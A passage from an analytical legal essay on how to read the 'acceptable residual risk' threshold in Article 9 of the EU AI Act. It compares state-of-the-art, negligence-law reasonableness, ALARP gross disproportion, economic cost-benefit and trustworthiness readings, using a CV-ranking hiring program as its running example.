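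In its December 2022 draft request for AI standards, the Commission defined the state of the art as "a developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. It need not include research that is still experimental. Fraser and Bello y Villarino find this definition vague "to the point of being circular". A provider that wants to know how far to reduce a risk has to look up the state of the art in the standards. The people who write the standards are supposed to follow the state of the art too, so neither they nor the provider has to decide how much risk is too much.

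It is also unclear whether the term means the most protective technique available or ordinary good practice. Suppose a few research teams have a reliable way to detect bias against disabled applicants, but no company selling hiring software uses it yet. Under the first meaning, the ranking firm has to adopt the method, while under the second it can wait until its competitors do. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think that for medical devices the term means something close to good industry practice.

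If that is also true for AI, the largest companies may end up setting the level of acceptable risk. In January 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to accept from AI. Fraser and Bello y Villarino attribute the decision to competition from OpenAI. If smaller providers treat Google's practice as the state of the art, a rule meant to exclude commercial considerations will depend on them.

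The final Article 9 no longer mentions the state of the art, but Article 8 mentions it for all the high-risk requirements, so this criticism still applies.

### What a defender can reply

The narrow reading does have a stopping point. Even the 2012 annexes let a manufacturer leave out a further type of measure that did not improve safety. The ranking firm could apply the same idea to a single risk, and stop retraining once another round no longer narrows the gap between equally qualified men and women. But it would still have to make a tiny improvement, even at enormous expense. A defender of this reading has to accept that result or concede that cost matters at some point.

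A provider does not have to ignore costs either. The European Environmental Bureau, which distrusts cost–benefit analysis, told edie that once the goal is set, a cost-effectiveness analysis may help to find the cheapest way to reach it. If two safeguards reduce bias equally well, the provider can choose the cheaper one. A separate document on costs would be harmless if it influenced only that choice.

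Relying on the state of the art is also easier to defend than the critics suggest. Legislators themselves tied risk reduction to it in the 2017 regulation on diagnostic tests. Recital 13, in the Johner Institut's online edition, states that manufacturers should reduce risks as far as possible "taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art" in medicine. A manufacturer that has fallen behind cannot use the expense of catching up as an excuse, and the required level of risk reduction rises as techniques improve.

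This reply works best where detailed standards exist, as they do for many medical devices. A manufacturer can look up a technical solution for a known hazard, such as how to keep patients from touching high-voltage parts. Most standards for high-risk AI are still missing, so a provider cannot look up how large a gap between men and women is too large.

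## The view that risk need only be reduced as far as is reasonable

Fraser and Bello y Villarino would let the provider stop reducing risk where a reasonable person would, rather than require it to reduce risk "as far as possible". They take the idea from negligence law, under which courts decide whether someone who caused harm was careless and has to pay for it.

Their 2023 article supports the Parliament's draft. The negotiators removed the word "reasonably" from the test for residual risk, and scholars disagree on whether the final Article 9 still permits the argument. But much of the article explains what a reasonable judgement involves, and the change does not affect that part.

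### Four factors from negligence law

In England, Australia and other common-law countries, a court deciding whether someone took reasonable care considers four factors: how likely the harm was, how severe it would be, what precautions would have cost, and how much they would have reduced the activity's usefulness. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), one of the cases that Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite, a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground, and it struck a woman on the road outside. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the club had not been negligent, mainly because the harm was so unlikely. Balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years.

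Courts in continental Europe weigh similar things. Article 4:102(1) of the Principles of European Tort Law, a set of model rules written by academics, asks what a reasonable person would do in the circumstances. It lists these considerations:

- the nature and value of the interest at stake
- how dangerous the activity is
- the expertise one can expect of the person carrying it on
- how foreseeable the damage is
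- how close the parties are, or how far one relies on the other
- the availability and cost of precautions or alternative methods

This list does not include the usefulness of the activity as a separate factor. Fraser and Bello y Villarino still see no great difference between the two traditions, and note that French and German legal writers mention all four of the common-law factors.

The firm that sells the CV-ranking program could consider the same factors before deciding whether to pay €200,000 for another round of retraining. Some wrongful rejections are almost certain, because the program handles so many applications. One rejection may do an applicant little harm, but if most employers in a town use the same program, the program could shut that person out of a whole trade. The retraining is expensive but would not make the program less useful.

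Courts seldom turn such considerations into a calculation, since nobody can put exact figures on the probabilities or the harm. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the general aim is to avoid precautions that are obviously excessive or obviously inadequate for the risk.

Supporters of this view admit that it is hard to hand judgements about what is reasonable to a technology company. Courts have constitutional authority to trade one person's interests against another's, and some critics still regard the "reasonable person" as a disguise for the judge's own preferences. An engineer lacks that authority and must also decide before the system is in use, whereas a judge can examine an accident that has already happened.

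Negligence law has always left the first decision about precautions to those who create the risk. The cricket club decided how high to build its fence, and the court reviewed that decision afterwards. But this arrangement depends on injured people going to court. Job applicants usually don't know when a program has ranked them too low, whereas someone hit by a cricket ball knows about it. Private judgement about risk therefore needs more outside control in hiring than it did in cricket, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino make their proposal conditional on such control.

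### Cost, usefulness and significance

Under a reasonableness standard, a provider may consider whether a safeguard is worth its cost, whether it makes the system less useful, and whether the risk is large enough to matter.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that providers are likely to pass the expense of risk management on to the public. If the price rises too far, people may lose access to a system that would have helped them. The systems that could do the most good may also be among the riskiest, because they are used where the stakes are high, as in medical triage, lending, hiring and the courts. Suppose the ranking program, though flawed, is fairer than a tired recruiter with four hundred CVs to read. If a safeguard made the program too expensive for small employers, their applicants would be left with the recruiter.

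This argument applies only when the cost would keep a beneficial system out of use, not when a firm could pay for the retraining but would rather keep its profit margin. Fraser and Bello y Villarino make the same distinction, which they take from ISO's guidance for medical devices. They give no example of an AI system that the cost of safety has kept off the market, so it is hard to know how often the problem arises.

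Safeguards can also reduce a system's usefulness. Speed limits are the standard example. A limit of 5 km/h would prevent nearly all serious road accidents, but cars would then be of little use, so societies accept some accidents in return for faster travel. Similarly, weakening the current in the electrosurgical unit makes it safer, but the unit stops cutting if the current is too weak. A ranking program could avoid many unfair rankings by not ranking applicants with close scores against each other, but the employer might then be left with three hundred unranked CVs.

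Road traffic and surgery are easier cases than hiring because the people at risk usually share in the benefit, while rejected applicants do not. Most people endangered by traffic also travel by road or buy goods that arrive by road, though a child walking to school bears the risk for little benefit. Fraser and Bello y Villarino mostly describe usefulness as value to the public, which suggests that an employer's convenience should count for little. But they do not require the benefit to reach the people at risk, and neither does negligence law. A provider that wanted to be fair to applicants could count only the benefits they share in, such as a less biased ranking or a quicker reply.

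Comparing risk with usefulness can also lead to a stricter result. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would keep a system off the market if its remaining risk were too high for the benefit it offers, even if the provider had taken every possible precaution. A program that guesses applicants' honesty from the style of their CVs would be a good candidate for exclusion, since its errors could be serious and its benefit is doubtful.

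The last consideration is whether a risk is significant enough to spend money on. As a risk gets smaller, further measures achieve less. Some negligence laws therefore require no precautions against insignificant risks; Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite a 2002 statute from New South Wales. If a formatting error sometimes swaps the applicants in places 380 and 381, the firm can reasonably leave the error uncorrected. A small disadvantage that always affects the same group is different, because it may combine with other disadvantages and because discrimination matters even when the effect on each person is slight.

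The Parliament proposed a limit of this kind for one step of Article 9, under which providers would evaluate only "significant" risks that came to light after sale. The final Act does not include this limit.

### ALARP and gross disproportion

A standard of reasonableness does not specify how much weight each factor gets. British safety law partly specifies this by giving risk more weight than cost. It requires employers to reduce many risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard specialists usually call "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

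The test comes from coal mining. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case note from a legal advice charity, the Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to secure the roof and sides of every "travelling road", an underground passage used by miners. An owner who failed to do so could escape civil liability only by proving that preventing the failure had not been reasonably practicable.

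In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a widow's claim against the public body that ran the mines, the Court of Appeal considered the phrase "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Bampton (2025), in slides on ALARP for the British Occupational Hygiene Society, quotes the judgment as also requiring the owner to do this weighing before the accident. The textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable* explains that such cases still shape how people understand the phrase in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974.

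In its staff guide *ALARP "at a glance"*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains how this differs from ordinary cost–benefit analysis. In an ordinary analysis, a measure is adopted only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, the employer must adopt the measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, so a measure may be compulsory even if it costs more than the harm it prevents. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not.

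The more serious the risk, the larger the disproportion has to be before the employer may refuse. The court in *Edwards* held that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide for British pipeline operators, reproduces the passage. The courts have never fixed a scale, and HSE has no formula either. Its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb that date from a 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. For risks to workers, costs may be up to 3 times the benefits before they count as grossly disproportionate. The factor is 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

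UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's approach, turns the test into a formula. An employer may leave out a measure if

cost of the measure ÷ benefit of the measure > disproportion factor

In the checklist's example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. Its probability is one in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The checklist values each death prevented at £1.25 million, each serious injury at £140,000 and each slight one at £11,000. Multiplied by the number of people, the probability and the 25 years, these values come to £6,250, £1,400 and £550, so eliminating the risk is worth £8,200. The checklist then multiplies this by 10 because the consequences would be so severe, which means it might be reasonable to spend up to about £82,000.

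That is a small sum for a disaster with 20 deaths because the estimated probability is low. The disproportion factor makes the result more cautious, but the result still depends on that estimate. If the true probability were one in 1,000, the same calculation would support spending £8.2 million.

British practice limits what an employer can justify with such calculations. According to UKOPA, a cost–benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering, and does not establish on its own that a risk is ALARP. The employer may count only its own costs, minus any savings from the measure. As benefits, it must count the reduction in risk to workers, the public and the wider community, even if they are not its customers. Under these rules, the ranking firm would have to count every applicant's loss, but could count the employers' inconvenience only to the extent that it reduced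 the firm's own income.

Most ALARP decisions involve no calculation. HSE first asks whether the employer follows recognised good practice, which HSE determines in discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. Only complex or unfamiliar situations call for a direct comparison of risk and sacrifice. Because it relies on good practice, ALARP deals better than the narrow reading of "as far as possible" with the problem that one more measure is always available. HSE rejects as fallacies the ideas that employers must adopt every conceivable control and that a few companies' unusually high standards automatically bind everyone else. But a provider of hiring software would have little recognised good practice to follow, so it would more often have to compare risk and sacrifice directly, which is the harder part of the method.

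### ALARP as a third way for AI

Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest ALARP as a possible compromise between the Commission's "as far as possible" and the Parliament's "as far as technically feasible", the wording now in the Act. They prefer the Parliament's wording, partly because the Commission has no history of interpreting it literally. But it does not mention cost, so they would have to soften it with other provisions on reasonableness. ALARP allows for cost from the start and still favours safety, which they consider compatible with the EU's precautionary tradition.

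They also think the test suits AI risks, some of which are very unlikely but would be very grave. A test that requires more as the danger grows gives such risks more weight than one that treats every unit of expected harm alike. They write that some practitioners use an exponential scale, although HSE's rules of thumb rise only from 2 to 10. This feature may matter less for hiring software, because its typical harm is common and moderate.

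Another attraction, in their view, is that risk managers already understand ALARP well. Recent events in Britain cast some doubt on this. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the government set up to review nuclear regulation, found in its interim report that companies and regulators interpreted "reasonably practicable" in a way that encouraged risk aversion and added cost and delay. In its final report, the taskforce proposed replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. The law firm Burges Salmon links the proposal to an earlier Supreme Court case, *Quantum v Baker*, in which a judgment called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute.

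The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry without reducing protection, and aimed to finish by the end of the year. Critics see a retreat from precaution. British Safety Council's *Is workplace health safe in 2026* complains that the review treats ALARP as too protective of health compared with the economic benefits of taking risks. Meanwhile, HSE (2025) is reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors.

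The dispute is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that ALARP would let AI companies cut corners, because the nuclear industry complains that the test makes it spend too much. But more than seventy-five years after *Edwards*, people still disagree about what "gross" means. Under ALARP, AI providers would know to err on the side of reducing risk, but they would still lack the certainty that Fraser and Bello y Villarino found missing from "as far as possible". The comparison with nuclear power is also limited, because nuclear operators answer to a specialist regulator, while most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance before sale.

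Supporters of a strict rule object that self-assessment lets a provider resolve uncertain figures in its own favour. Fraser and Bello y Villarino respond that their approach requires the law to make clear that cost and risk do not carry equal weight, and that providers must resolve uncertainty in favour of precaution.

ALARP puts the burden of proof on the party that wants to leave a safeguard out. HSE also expects a sensitivity analysis, in which the employer tests whether changing its assumptions changes the answer. UKOPA's practical rule is that if the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, a cost above the permitted limit but less than three times as high is not convincing evidence against the measure, unless the employer has already used the most cautious figures.

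In the retraining case, the rule works against a firm that relies on optimistic guesses. If the firm estimates that fifty people a year would benefit but the true number could be a hundred and fifty, it has to show that retraining would still be grossly disproportionate at the higher number. A dishonest firm could overstate the certainty of its estimates, so someone still has to check them.

As another condition, Fraser and Bello y Villarino want regulators with political legitimacy to make, or at least guide, decisions on acceptable risk. They suggest guidance from an AI Office or, if standards do not protect fundamental rights well enough, common specifications from the Commission. This is their main reply to the objection that engineers lack a mandate, because a company would apply principles that a public body had set. The AI Office now exists, and the final Act still allows common specifications,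 but the Commission has not yet published its guidelines on the obligations for high-risk systems. Until it does, a provider would have to apply a reasonableness test largely on its own.

They also want the people whom a system affects to have a meaningful say in which risks are acceptable. For the ranking program, the firm might ask disabled applicants and parents returning to work which errors would harm them most, and whether the time saved is worth those errors. This would help with the gap between those who benefit and those who bear the risk, because applicants could challenge the value the firm puts on their losses, though they would not have a veto. The final Act mentions such involvement only in Recital 65, so the condition that would help applicants most is not a binding part of the risk management duty.

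### An economic version

In 2026, a law professor at the University of Münster made a more economic version of the argument, this time for the final Act. In this version, the provider keeps adding safeguards as long as the next one prevents more harm than its marginal cost, meaning the cost of adding it.

American judges have used a similar idea since *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), another case that Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away, and Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. The Münster proposal applies this to each additional measure and also counts lost usefulness as a cost. As a formula, the provider must take a measure if

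ΔC + ΔU < ΔR

where ΔC is what the measure costs the provider, ΔU is the value of the usefulness it takes away, and ΔR is the reduction in expected harm (probability times severity, in money). If the first round of retraining would prevent fifty wrongful rejections, the second ten and the third two, and each costs the same, the firm should stop before the first round that costs more than the harm it would prevent.

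In the second step, the provider weighs the residual risk of the whole system against its usefulness to society. A very useful system may pass with a slightly higher risk, while a less useful one with a comparable risk may fail. The proposal contrasts medical devices with AI in recreational boats and systems that decide whether employees get a bonus. It gives no formula for weighing risk against usefulness, so this step requires judgement.

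The case for the first step is that anything stricter wastes resources. If a safeguard costs €200,000 and prevents harm worth €50,000, society is €150,000 worse off, and some providers may abandon useful systems because of such costs. The reasoning is sound if the figures are right and include all the harm. But it gives applicants little reason to accept the result, because the firm can keep the money it saves instead of spending it on protecting others.

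The difference from ALARP is easiest to see in the same notation. ALARP requires a measure unless

ΔC > k × ΔR

where k is the disproportion factor, normally greater than 1 and larger for graver risks. The economic rule sets k at 1 for every risk. It therefore lets a provider refuse any measure that costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents, and the owner of the chemical plant could stop at £8,200 instead of about £82,000. It is also less cautious about uncertainty. Under ALARP, a modest error in the estimate of harm often makes no difference, because the cost has to exceed the benefit by a wide margin. Under the economic rule, the same error can decide whether the firm has to act, which makes an optimistic estimate more valuable to the provider.

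The proposal also applies the marginal rule to the search for unknown risks. A provider would run another round of testing only if the expected reduction in harm exceeded the cost of the tests. Under the proposal, the search need not be more expensive for possible disasters than for minor harms, because the decision depends on the effectiveness and cost of the next test. This is true of a test with almost no chance of finding anything, but when a test has a realistic chance of revealing a grave risk, the severity of that risk is part of the expected benefit, so the rule itself should require a more expensive search.

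The second step can be stricter than the first, since it may keep a system of little value off the market even after the provider has taken every worthwhile measure. It can also count usefulness in the provider's favour twice. The ranking firm could leave out a safeguard because it would make the program less useful, and then cite that usefulness to justify the risk the safeguard would have removed. The British form of ALARP prevents some of this, because no benefit–cost calculation can justify an intolerable risk. The Münster proposal has no comparable upper limit.

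An economic test also does little for people who bear a risk without sharing in the benefit. It adds up gains and losses across society, so a large saving for employers can outweigh the harm to rejected applicants even if nobody compensates them. ALARP gives those applicants' losses extra weight when the provider chooses safeguards, though it does not compensate them either.

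## The view that trustworthiness should guide the threshold

Under an economic test, the risk that remains is acceptable once the firm behind the CV-ranking program has adopted every safeguard worth its cost, but this gives rejected applicants little reason to accept that risk. Reading "acceptable" in light of the Act's aim of trustworthy AI could give them one. Residual risk would then be acceptable if the people exposed to it could reasonably trust the system and the organisations behind it.

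The legal argument for this reading is that EU courts interpret unclear provisions, such as the one on acceptable risk, partly in light of a law's purpose, and the AI Act's purpose includes promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI (Article 1). Under Recital 7, the rules for high-risk systems should also take account of the 2019 ethics guidelines that define trustworthy AI.

Trust is also connected to residual risk. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party despite risk and uncertainty about that party's intentions. If no risk remained, nobody would need to trust anyone. An applicant who sends a CV to an employer that uses the ranking program risks an unfair result, without knowing how carefully the firm tested the program. A firm that took trust as its standard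 would have to consider what would justify the applicant in taking that risk.

### From the 2019 guidelines to Article 1

The Act's idea of trustworthy AI comes from the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission had appointed to advise it. Under the guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical, and robust both technically and socially. Seven more specific requirements follow from these three components.

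Acceptability was already part of the idea of trustworthiness. As Laux and colleagues point out, under the guidelines developers should prevent "unacceptable harm" and consider whether a system makes "an unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions". The guidelines do not define that amount. They usually allow developers to balance conflicting ethical principles, but they rule out any trade-off involving absolute rights, such as human dignity. A system that depends on such a trade-off should not go ahead in that form.

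The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gave trust an economic purpose. Its "twin objective" was to promote the use of AI and to address its risks, and it described trustworthiness as "a prerequisite" for the uptake of AI. Future rules were meant to create an "ecosystem of trust" that gave citizens the confidence to use AI and companies the legal certainty to develop it. The White Paper did not use the notion of acceptable risk, but the 2021 proposal for the AI Act combined the White Paper's objectives with the guidelines' language of acceptability. The proposal stated the aim of trustworthy AI only in its memorandum and recitals, while the final Act states it in Article 1.

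### What the seven requirements could add

The guidelines do not explain how to use the seven requirements to judge residual risk, but each of them could affect the judgement.

| Requirement | What the guidelines expect | How it could affect the judgement on the ranking program |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People make informed decisions and keep control | A wrong ranking is less serious if a recruiter can notice and reverse it |
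| Technical robustness and safety | Accurate, reliable and reproducible results, with a fallback plan | The firm has to count unstable results, such as a CV that ranks differently each time |
| Privacy and data governance | Good data, and access only for those entitled to it | A leak of CVs counts even if every ranking is fair |
| Transparency | Traceable decisions and suitable explanations | An error that applicants cannot discover is likely to last longer |
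| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias, access for disabled people, and a say for stakeholders | A low average error rate is not enough if the errors fall on one group |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Benefits for everyone, including future generations | The effect of many employers using the same program counts |
| Accountability | Audits and accessible redress | A wrongful rejection is worse if the applicant has no way to challenge it |

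The list makes a provider consider more than how often its program is wrong. Oversight, transparency and accountability also affect how severe the harm is, because people can correct a mistake they know about. But none of the requirements is quantified, and they can conflict. For example, a provider may need data on ethnicity to detect bias, but collecting it can reduce privacy.

Recital 27 of the final Act recalls the seven principles but describes them as non-binding. Articles 10 to 15 turn several of them into duties that a provider must meet in any case, but societal and environmental well-being has no direct counterpart there. In July 2020 the High-Level Expert Group on AI converted its guidelines into a checklist that developers and deployers fill in themselves, so the problem of a company judging its own product remains.

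### Whether software can be trustworthy at all

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) sets out the reasoning behind this objection. On this view, to be trustworthy, someone must have the right motives or goodwill, or respect moral obligations towards the person who trusts them. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations, so they can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy.

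Other philosophers avoid the conclusion by treating trust as a matter of evidence. In one version, a doctor trusts a diagnostic system once she relies on it without continuing to check its performance. This account explains how people can trust machines, but Zanotti and colleagues object that it hardly separates trust from ordinary reliance, such as reliance on a laptop battery. A ranking program could be highly reliable in this sense and still disadvantage women every time.

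They propose keeping trust in AI separate from trust between people, and using the term for the ethical choices made in designing and using a system. This is probably the most useful meaning for Article 9, because it directs attention to the firm's decisions, such as whether career gaps should lower a score. It also makes judging trustworthiness largely a matter of judging people, and the firm that ranks applicants is better placed than its program to have goodwill towards them.

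### Trust, trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Laux and colleagues argue that the 2021 proposal conflated trustworthiness with acceptable risk, so that a system counted as trustworthy once experts had found its risks acceptable. The proposal never stated this as a definition, so they infer it from several passages. Conformity assessment before sale was meant to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness", the high-risk requirements were meant to keep out "unacceptable" risks, and residual risk had to be acceptable. All three passages remain in the final Act, in Recital 123, Recital 46 and Article 9(5) respectively.

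The word "conflation" may be a little strong, because high-risk systems also had to meet requirements on data, oversight and accuracy. But the judgement on acceptable risk also affects those requirements through Article 8.

Trust, trustworthiness and acceptable risk do not always occur together. Trust is an attitude, which a survey of applicants can measure. Trustworthiness is the quality of deserving trust, and acceptability is a judgment about a risk. An applicant may trust a biased program because a numerical score looks objective. Another, from a group that employers have long discriminated against, may distrust a program that has passed every test, and Laux and colleagues regard such distrust as reasonable. A firm might also keep the risk at an acceptable level but not deserve trust, for instance if it would hide a fault it discovered later.

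They also argue that trustworthiness develops over time, through repeated checks, communication and accountability, and that it depends on both the system and the institution using it. They therefore consider it futile to label a complex system trustworthy before it goes on sale. This is slightly unfair to the proposal, which already required continuous risk management and monitoring after sale. A law about sales still has to involve a yes-or-no decision on a particular day about whether to sell a system, but it need not present a "yes" as proof that people should trust the system from then on.

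Their remaining objection is about who judges whether a risk is acceptable. Some scholars of risk regulation want experts to decide because laypeople and politicians weigh the costs and benefits of new technology badly. Others accept that experts know more but deny that this entitles them to a greater say in which risks a society takes. Laux and colleagues read the proposal as mostly leaving the decision to experts, who would usually be the developers themselves. Article 3 of the proposal defined providers, users and distributors, but not the people about whom a system makes decisions. The final Article 3 still has no general definition of them. Affected people have gained a right to complain to an authority and, for most Annex III uses, a right to an explanation from the deployer, but both rights help only after the provider has judged the risks.

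### What research on trust has found

To find out when regulation might produce well-placed trust, Laux and colleagues reviewed research on AI in the public sector. They searched two databases in April 2022 and found 541 different papers. Screening the titles, keywords and abstracts left 109, and reading the full texts left 71. They classed 38 as mainly normative, or about what should happen, and 33 as mainly empirical. For close analysis, they kept only papers on citizens' trust in public institutions that treated trust as the result to be explained, which left 13 normative and 9 empirical papers.

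The normative papers mostly favour public accountability through measures such as impact assessments, explanations, ways to challenge a decision, and participation in development and testing. Several also acknowledge that ordinary citizens lack the knowledge to use these measures well. Consent also means little in public services when people have no alternative to the AI system. Job applicants have a similar problem if every large employer in their field uses the same program.

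Studies of whether people trust algorithms have had mixed results. Kennedy and colleagues found that people predicting geopolitical events and reoffending gave more weight to advice from algorithms than from humans, even experts. But in an experiment by Yalcin and colleagues, US residents trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones and were less willing to take a case to an algorithmic court. Aoki found that people in Japan trusted government chatbots less on parental support than on sorting waste. In a second study by Aoki, on nursing care plans, more respondents trusted an AI-assisted plan when they were told that a human was still involved in the decision.

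British research that Drew reports bears more directly on acceptable risk. Participants first considered whether a government project had a worthwhile aim and whether data science added anything to older methods. They then weighed the expected benefits against privacy and unintended consequences. This resembles a risk–benefit test, although the participants were judging public policy, not a commercial product.

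It is unclear whether trust makes a risk seem acceptable or an acceptable risk produces trust. Laux and colleagues draw on earlier risk research, including a study of food technologies. This research shows a strong correlation between trust in the institutions that manage a risk and people's willingness to accept it, but there is evidence for influence in both directions. Trust and acceptance may also both simply express a general liking or dislike of the technology. If trust comes first, people must already trust the Act for it to make AI acceptable. If acceptance comes first, AI's results in practice will matter more.

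This uncertainty makes opinion surveys a poor guide to the threshold. If most applicants told a pollster that they accepted the ranking program's risks, their answer might reflect their opinion of the government or of computers rather than the size of the risk. Companies could also manipulate the result. Laux and colleagues warn that a human's presence can raise trust even when that person has almost no effect on the decision. A firm could add a recruiter who approves every ranking without reading it, and applicants might trust the program more without being any safer.

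None of the empirical studies in the sample had participants from the EU, and the authors do not regard the findings as generalisable. They also caution that lessons from the private sector do not transfer easily to public services. The reverse is probably also true, so the results may have little bearing on hiring by companies. The distinction between trust and trustworthiness does not depend on these studies.

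### Trust in the controls around a system

Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, defend the Act's approach, based on the text Parliament approved in March 2024. They think trust and trustworthiness should be considered together. Nobody has time to investigate every system they encounter, so the Act divides the work among providers, deployers and authorities. Its requirements serve as "proxies of trustworthiness", evidence that stands in for what a layperson cannot examine. An applicant would not need to understand the ranking program if she had good reason to rely on the people checking it.

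This answers part of the criticism, because a law can give people good grounds for trust without having to make them feel it. It also explains how an opaque system might be acceptable. Ho and Caals argue that explainability is only one condition of trustworthiness, and that other controls may justify using a system that nobody fully understands.

Their own hospital example shows where the defence is weakest. A patient may find that the hospital has thorough, up-to-date procedures and still not trust it, because she doubts that the staff care about patients or will follow the procedures faithfully. The same doubt is stronger with the ranking firm, which assesses its own compliance with the procedure. Laux and colleagues argue that laypeople need impartial intermediaries to check these things. They were worried even about notified bodies, which the provider chooses and pays, and the ranking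 firm does not have to use one.

The defence also becomes circular if it has to set the threshold. One of the controls applicants would be relying on is the judgement that residual risk is acceptable. The firm cannot tell them to trust the program because its risk is acceptable if it defines acceptable risk as the level at which they can trust the program.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino avoid the circularity by applying trustworthiness only to the judgement about risk. That judgement deserves trust if its reasons are visible and the people who make or guide it have a legitimate claim to do so. They object to "as far as possible" partly on these grounds, since the phrase can make a choice between people's interests look like a technical finding. If the firm wrote that it had rejected another round of retraining because €200,000 was too much to spend on fifty applicants a year, others could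 at least dispute the reason.

They were writing about the drafts, and the final Act only partly supports this version. Providers must describe their risk management system in the technical documentation, which authorities can inspect on request. But the final Act leaves out the proposed duty to inform deployers of accepted risks, and applicants have no right to see the documentation. Few people other than officials can therefore see the reasons.

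### Recent work on the final Act

Later authors have mostly applied the same criticism to the law as adopted. *Technology and (Dis)Trust*, a collection of short essays by Bogucki, Fedorczyk and colleagues (2025), includes three that bear on the threshold, at least indirectly. In one contribution, *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026), Unver argues that the Act turns trustworthiness into compliance, creating a "trust gap" between systems that meet the formal criteria and systems that people trust. Unver would narrow this gap through participatory risk assessment, citizens' panels and a role for civil society in standard-setting and certification.

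These proposals would give applicants a say in which errors matter most, but applicants may not agree. Those who have been out of work for years may want different things from a ranking program than those with ordinary careers, and a panel would still need a rule for settling the dispute.

In the same collection, Toscano takes the opposite starting point and argues that the EU should build its rules on "institutionalised distrust", a legal presumption that providers and deployers may abuse their power. On this view, transparency duties, audits and human oversight give people grounds for trust, and without enough distrust in the law, people rely blindly on opaque systems. Applying this to Article 9 would put the burden of proof on the firm, much as ALARP does. That helps in uncertain cases, but it does not determine how much risk the firm may leave once the evidence is complete.

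Bogucki's essay uses a case study of loan officers working with an AI system. According to the editors' summary, trust comes from being able to question and contest the system's advice, not from transparency alone. However, this is mainly the officers' trust, while borrowers bear the risk of wrongly losing a loan.

*Beyond Digital Pessimism*, by Richards and colleagues, makes a more demanding proposal. It argues that EU digital laws, including the AI Act, fall short of securing consumers' trust, and would add duties of honesty, protection and loyalty. Loyalty would require companies to put consumers' interests before their own. This would affect the threshold directly, since a loyal provider could hardly refuse a safeguard just to protect its profit. But the Act contains no such duty. Because the ranking firm's customers are employers, the law would also have to extend loyalty to applicants,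 whose interests sometimes conflict with those of employers.

### Whether trustworthiness gives a stopping point

Suppose that after retraining, 50 of every 100 qualified men reach the shortlist, and 46 of every 100 equally qualified women do. The firm has to decide whether it may sell the program with this gap.

Measuring how much applicants trust the program would not settle whether a gap of four in a hundred is unfair, for the reasons that apply to surveys generally. The seven requirements do not settle this either, because the guidelines state that developers must avoid unfair bias, and whether the gap is unfair is the point in dispute. The firm could instead ask whether it would be reasonable for a well-informed woman with a real choice to submit her CV. That question is better because it takes her point of view. To answer it, though, the firm needs to know what she may reasonably expect,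 and to work that out it must consider the cost of closing the gap, the usefulness of the program or the law on discrimination.

Trustworthiness can still change the outcome by lowering the residual risk. Some wrongly rejected women will get an interview after all if the provider tells applicants about the gap, offers a prompt review by a recruiter and measures the gap again every three months, but not if it keeps the gap secret. The program makes equally many mistakes in both cases, but it does less harm in the first, so its risk is lower under the Act's definition.

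The trustworthiness view can also justify a refusal without fixing a number. If the firm has no data on how the program treats disabled applicants, it has no basis for claiming that they should accept the risk. It would have to test the program further, restrict its intended purpose or keep it off the market. The guidelines' rule on absolute rights would stop a sale more directly, even if the provider had been fully open and an independent body had checked its work. But the rule covers only rights that may not be balanced against other interests, and a developer who believes that a four-point gap leaves everyone's dignity intact will not think it applies.

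## The view that fundamental rights cannot be treated as acceptable risk

The 2019 guidelines rule out trade-offs only for absolute rights. Several legal scholars go further and doubt that "acceptable risk" suits any fundamental right, including privacy and non-discrimination. European law already has a test that requires a justification for interfering with a right, whereas Article 9 requires a judgement about the probability and severity of harm.

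### The Charter's test

The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter) has the same legal force as the EU treaties, and its Article 52(1) sets the conditions for limiting a right. Suppose a city council buys a version of the CV-ranking program that also searches applicants' social media posts for signs of unreliability. The search interferes with every applicant's privacy, even if no data leak and every ranking is correct. A court would go through these steps:

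1. The search needs a basis in law that is clear enough for applicants to foresee it.
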